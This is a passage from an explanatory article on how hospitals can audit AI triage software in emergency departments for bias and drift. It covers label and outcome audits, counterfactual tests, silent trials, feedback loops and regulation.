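Suppose the nurse gives the 61-year-old with nausea level 3, and a model trained on conventional labels predicts a 3% risk of critical care and a 1% risk of an emergency procedure. Her combined risk is at most 4%, which is below the cut-off, so she stays at level 3. Now suppose that the follow-up of patients sent home and the random testing show that one in five such emergencies had gone unrecorded. Her corrected risk is 5%, and the software raises her to level 2. If every room is full, she still has to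 wait, but her place among the other level 2 patients depends on how much harm another hour could do if she is having a heart attack.

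## Which audits would show that priority has drifted from need?

Even a well-specified system can stop ranking patients by need after launch. The 61-year-old with nausea reaches level 2 only if the corrected labels are right, the cut-off stays at 4.8% and the nurse accepts the recommendation, and all of these can change. Hospitals can check for this in several ways, but each uses different evidence of need and so misses different patients.

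### Auditing the label

A label audit checks whether the software predicts the right outcome. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) advises a hospital to begin by listing every tool that informs decisions, including simple point scores, and to put one senior person in charge of the list. For each tool, the auditor writes down the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, and the actual target, which is the recorded variable the tool predicts. The actual target can be hard to find. In the playbook's example, a team leader says that a tool predicts "risk", and the auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs.

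The playbook also covers the ESI, whose ideal target is a condition that needs immediate attention. Its actual target is the nurse's rating of acuity and the resources the patient will probably use. Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high because equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources depending on their race and insurance.

Next, the auditor sorts patients into bands by score and compares groups within each band, first on the label and then on the best available measure of need. In this invented example, the label is intensive care or death in hospital:

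| Patients with scores of 2% to 3% | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Had the recorded label | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Died within 7 days or needed time-critical treatment, anywhere | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The last row shows that patients in group two were one and a half times as likely to have an emergency as patients in group one with the same scores, even though the tool looks fair when judged by the label alone.

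Obermeyer and colleagues ran such an audit of triage at a large academic medical centre. Emergency physicians and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team identified them in the records using diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than in Black patients. The team cared more about missed emergencies than about false alarms because a rapid first assessment uses few resources, though that reasoning is weaker when every room is full.

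Any single measure of need will miss some patients, so the playbook recommends repeating the comparison with several.

The choice of groups also affects whether an audit detects drift. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023) notes that diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients, so an audit that groups both as "Asian" could miss opposite errors that cancel out. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns against checking age and ethnicity only separately, because an older patient from a minority background who also faces a language barrier may be at greater risk than either check suggests.

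### Following low-priority patients

In an outcome audit, the hospital checks what happened over the following week to everyone placed at triage levels 3 to 5. It needs its own records, records from other hospitals and the death register. It counts deaths, emergency treatment and return visits that end in admission, and it includes patients who left before a clinician saw them. Those patients have a triage level but no diagnosis, so staff may have to telephone a sample of them.

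This audit can find needs that nobody recognised during the visit. If the 61-year-old goes home with antacids and dies two days later, the hospital's own records may show a short, successful visit, but the death register will record the death. The audit alone can't establish whether the triage nurse or the physician made the mistake, or whether faster care would have helped. It also misses people who waited hours in severe pain and then recovered.

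Deaths are too rare for most comparisons between groups. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* covers about 250,000 visits but does not examine deaths from undertriage because there were too few. In the Medicare study of early deaths after discharge, about 12 of every 10,000 patients sent home died unexpectedly within a week. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 10,000 such patients a year would have too few deaths for much statistical analysis, but a clinician could read the record of each one.

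### Reviewing low-priority cases blind

Blinded review can find errors that did no lasting harm. The auditor draws a random sample of low-priority visits and removes the triage level, the software's score and everything staff recorded after triage. The auditor also mixes in some level 2 cases so that reviewers can't assume every case was low priority. Two clinicians independently assign a level to each case, and a third settles disagreements. The hospital should report how often the first two agreed, because the review is weak evidence if they rarely did.

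Suppose the reviewers find that 9 of 300 low-priority patients should have been at level 1 or 2. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 5.6%. Even if they find none, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 300 patients a year in a department with 30,000 low-priority visits. Reviewing extra cases that the software moved down would reveal more about the software, as long as the auditor doesn't treat those cases as typical of the whole department.

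Reviewers see only what the nurse wrote. If the nurse never asked about the ache in the woman's upper abdomen, the review will probably confirm the wrong level. Reviewers may also underrate vague complaints, as nurses do.

### Changing one detail

Hospitals can use the counterfactual audit that researchers applied to language models. It needs no outcome data and doesn't affect any patient's care, so hospitals can run it before launch and again whenever the vendor updates the software.

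Aljohani and colleagues show why the order of the steps matters. They first ran the same records through each model five times. One model gave the same answer all five times for only 3.7% of records, so they left it out of the later bias tests. They also added details that should change the urgency level, such as an active seizure. Without this check, a model that ignored all added text would look perfectly fair. Their fine-tuned model chose a more urgent level every time, and the version without fine-tuning did so in 86% of cases.

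The auditor should compare two added details with each other as well as with the original record, since any extra line can change a model's answer. The fine-tuned model chose a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases when told that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday arrival. It did so less often when told that the department was crowded (6.0%) than when told it was quiet (9.9%). The first comparison suggests that the model lowers priority when staff are stretched, but the second does not support this, so a hospital would need to test several wordings before drawing a conclusion.

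Setting the limits in advance helps. Before testing any model, Young and Matthews set theirs at a change of level in 5% of pairs. Random variation alone can exceed that limit, so a hospital should also set a limit on how far the changes favour one group.

The audit covers only the details that somebody thought to change. If it uses patients whose later deterioration is known, as Jarrett's team did, it also shows whether a change made the priority worse. The hospital still needs a separate calibration check, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other, as DeepSeek did.

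### Running the software silently

Before launch, the software can run in a silent trial, scoring every arriving patient without showing anyone the result. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running custom models inside an electronic medical record, reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than when tested on old records. Possible reasons include changes in the data over time and information that was in the research database but unavailable live. The paper recommends basing the final launch decision on the silent trial's results.

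The most useful result of a silent trial of a triage tool is a list of the patients the tool would have moved down. The hospital can check how many of them needed time-critical treatment. Few deaths among them would not show that the lower priority was safe, because they received earlier care under the nurse's higher priority.

Silent running provides the last outcomes that the software hasn't influenced, which later audits will need as a baseline. It can't show how nurses will respond to the recommendations or what will happen to everyone else in the queue.

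### How many visits an audit needs

Small gaps between groups take a great many visits to detect. For two groups of equal size, with undertriage rates p₁ and p₂, the number of visits needed in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Kaiser's overall undertriage rate was 3.3%, so a group with an 18% higher risk would have a rate of 3.9%.

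| Comparison | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Undertriage of 3.9% against 3.3% | About 15,100 visits |
| Serious undertriage of 1.3% against 1.1% | About 46,500 visits |
| Undertriage of 6.6% against 3.3% | About 670 visits |
| Sensitivity of 70% against 80% | About 290 critically ill patients, or 14,500 visits if 2% of patients are critically ill |

Suppose a department has 60,000 visits a year and 5% are by patients from a small minority. Collecting 15,000 visits by that group would take five years. Comparing the group with all other patients reduces the requirement to about 8,500 visits, but collecting those would still take nearly three years, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. A system with a million visits a year and the same mix of patients could collect 8,500 in about two months, so smaller hospitals should pool their audits.

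An audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. With 3,000 visits in each group and identical observed rates, the true gap could still be about 0.9 percentage points, larger than the 0.6 points in the first row. The hospital should publish the range of gaps consistent with its data instead of reporting that it found no bias.

### When success looks like failure

After launch, the software changes the outcomes that auditors use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure, and clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone in time to prevent it. The model then appears to have overstated the risk.

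Invented figures show how large the effect can be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Would have deteriorated without the software | 100 | 50 |
| Deteriorated with the software in use | 50 | 50 |

The software prevented half the deteriorations among flagged patients. But an auditor who sees only the last row will calculate that 5% of the alerts were right and that sensitivity was 50%, when the true figures are 10% and 67%.

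Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose adding the prevented cases back, estimating their number from how well the treatment works and how many more patients received it after launch. In their simulations, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 40% for the observed sensitivity and about 65% for the share of correct alerts. The corrected figures were close to the true values. On real patients, the method depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether some unrecorded factor has biased that estimate.

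Ansari and colleagues also show that the outcomes of patients without an alert remain usable, provided the software affects care only through its alerts. In a queue, the software also affects patients without an alert, because moving flagged patients forward makes the others wait longer. An auditor should therefore compare unflagged patients with similar patients from the silent period. If 70 of the 9,000 now deteriorate instead of 50, the software may be helping some patients at the expense of others.

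A change in AUC is just as hard to interpret. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, consider a simple case in which a hospital used to treat everyone alike and now treats only patients above a risk threshold. If nobody was treated before and the treatment works, high-risk patients benefit and the AUC falls. If everyone was treated before, low-risk patients lose an effective treatment, and the AUC falls because they are harmed. A triage tool can give attention to some patients and take it from others at the same time.

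Their work also shows that AUC can rise while patients are harmed. In one of their examples, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, which makes the model look more accurate than before. Good calibration isn't evidence of benefit either, because in this setting a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed any treatment that affects the outcome.

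van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes, and ideally running a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. For triage, it would be better to randomise whole departments. If only half the nurses in a department had the software, their patients would still compete with everyone else's for the same rooms.

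### Retraining on the software's own results

In the invented example, retraining the model on the new data would lead it to predict a 5% risk for patients like the flagged ones. If the cut-off is 8%, the next such patients would lose their priority, and once again 10% of them would deteriorate.

Researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan simulated this kind of problem in intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Having a model for kidney injury already in use also reduced the specificity of a new model for predicting deaths by 8% to 15%.

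*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the opposite error. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the patient loses access to a life-saving treatment and dies, and retraining reinforces the prediction. This error is less likely in triage, where a high predicted risk usually brings more attention. If a patient with a low score collapses in the waiting room, the record shows it, and retraining will raise the scores of similar patients.

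The danger in triage comes from unrecorded outcomes. A low-scoring patient who leaves unseen and dies at home may appear in the training data as having been fine. Undertesting can also lower the next model's scores, as it can in diabetes screening. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows mathematically that repeated retraining on only the observed outcomes can fail to reach a stable model, even where retraining on complete data would reach one.

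A hospital can limit the damage by keeping the data from the silent period and recording, for every later visit, the score, the software version, whether the nurse saw the recommendation and what the nurse did. Without these records, a developer can't tell which patients' care the software changed. The outcome audit and the tests on randomly chosen patients supply some of the missing labels.

### Overrides and moving cut-offs

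A fair model can still produce an unfair queue if staff follow it unevenly. Suppose the software identifies 85 of 100 critically ill patients in each of two groups, and nurses accept 90% of these recommendations for one group but 70% for the other. If nurses don't catch any of the patients the software missed, about 77 patients in the first group get high priority and only about 60 in the second.

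To detect this, the hospital has to store both the software's level and the nurse's final level. Physician's Weekly describes a Canadian study with this design, which compared the two levels on hospital admission, intensive care consultation and death. The auditor should separate overrides that raised a patient's level from those that lowered it, and check the outcomes of both kinds by group.

The evidence on uneven overrides is thin and mostly not about triage. At a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, clinicians overrode 82.3% of electronic alerts for Black patients and 81.3% for White patients, across more than five million alerts. Individual clinicians differed much more from one another. Such high rates suggest that staff found most of the alerts useless, so the findings may not apply to how nurses treat a triage recommendation they see once per patient.

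Even a fairly thorough audit can lack this information. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* summarises a 2025 study by Colacci and colleagues of CHARTwatch, a ward alert at a large academic hospital. Sensitivity was similar across the groups they checked, and deaths among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. But the researchers had no data on how clinicians responded to alerts, and too few deaths and intensive care transfers to study combinations of patient characteristics.

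Among homeless patients, the share with new orders recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The summary presents this as better care for a group whose wishes often went unrecorded. That may be right, but the rise could also mean that staff encouraged more of these patients to forgo resuscitation. An auditor could check by counting how many of the orders were for resuscitation and how many were against it.

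Managers may also raise a cut-off to relieve crowding. If a department with 60,000 visits a year raises the level 2 cut-off from 2.5% to 4%, and 2% of patients have risks between those figures, 1,200 people a year lose priority. At an average risk of 3%, about 36 of them will be critically ill. Software that adjusts its cut-offs to keep a fixed share of patients at each level can have the same effect without anyone choosing it, because the cut-off rises whenever patients are sicker than usual. The hospital should log every change with the reason and the name of the person responsible, and follow the patients who fall between the old and new cut-offs.

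### When to pause the software

Obermeyer and colleagues advise first retraining a biased tool on a better label, then looking for other fixes such as new data, and suspending the tool if neither works. An emergency department may need to act before retraining is possible. The triggers below are proposals, and the hospital should set its own limits before launch, when nobody has a result to defend.

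| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Vital signs or medical histories stop reaching the software | Pause at once |
| A patient whom the software moved down dies or nearly dies while waiting | Stop all downgrades until clinicians have reviewed the case |
| Blinded review finds more undertriage among downgraded patients than the agreed limit | Stop all downgrades |
| Sensitivity in any group falls clearly below that of nurses in the silent period | Pause, or require a nurse's decision before the recommendation appears |
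| Deterioration rises among unflagged patients | Check waiting times and staffing; pause if neither explains it |
| An updated version fails the counterfactual audit | Keep the old version |
| Someone has changed a cut-off without approval | Restore it and follow the affected patients |

A falling AUC should prompt an investigation, but it isn't on the list because it may mean that the software is working. Pausing the software also has a drawback, because nurses alone miss some patients it would have found. Stopping only the downgrades keeps much of the benefit while the hospital investigates.

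Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a hospital tests one group every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing is wrong. The hospital could instead keep a running total of how far missed cases exceed the expected number, and start a review only when the excess builds up. Ansari and colleagues note that one version of this method became less effective in simulations as clinicians trusted the model more, because the clinicians' actions hid more of the outcomes.

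### Who requires any of this in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in Annex III, which makes them high-risk. The main duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

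AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028 to comply, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. Some triage software may fall into both categories, and its vendor would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

Once the duties apply, developers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after launch, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. Hospitals will have to monitor the system in use. The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick notes, which could help auditors compare groups.

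US agencies have been revising their health-technology rules, so a hospital should check the current text of each rule before relying on it. The 2024 non-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, covers health programmes that receive federal money. As issued, it forbids discrimination through decision-support tools, whether automated or not, so it applies to the ESI as well as to software. From May 2025 it also required reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, a hospital could have missed the care-management software that predicted cost, which did not use race. The general ban would still have applied to that software.

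A second federal rule from 2024 required developers of certified medical-record software to let users see how the predictive tools they supply were trained, tested and checked for fairness. It did not require a label audit, and in December 2025 the responsible office proposed removing even these disclosure requirements.

In the United States, whether triage software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, and the agency revised that guidance in January 2026. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed the agency's principles for monitoring AI devices and found that they focused mainly on predictive performance, which can improve while patients are being harmed. Neither the EU Act nor these US rules specifically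 require hospitals to find out what happened to the patients they placed at the back of the queue.
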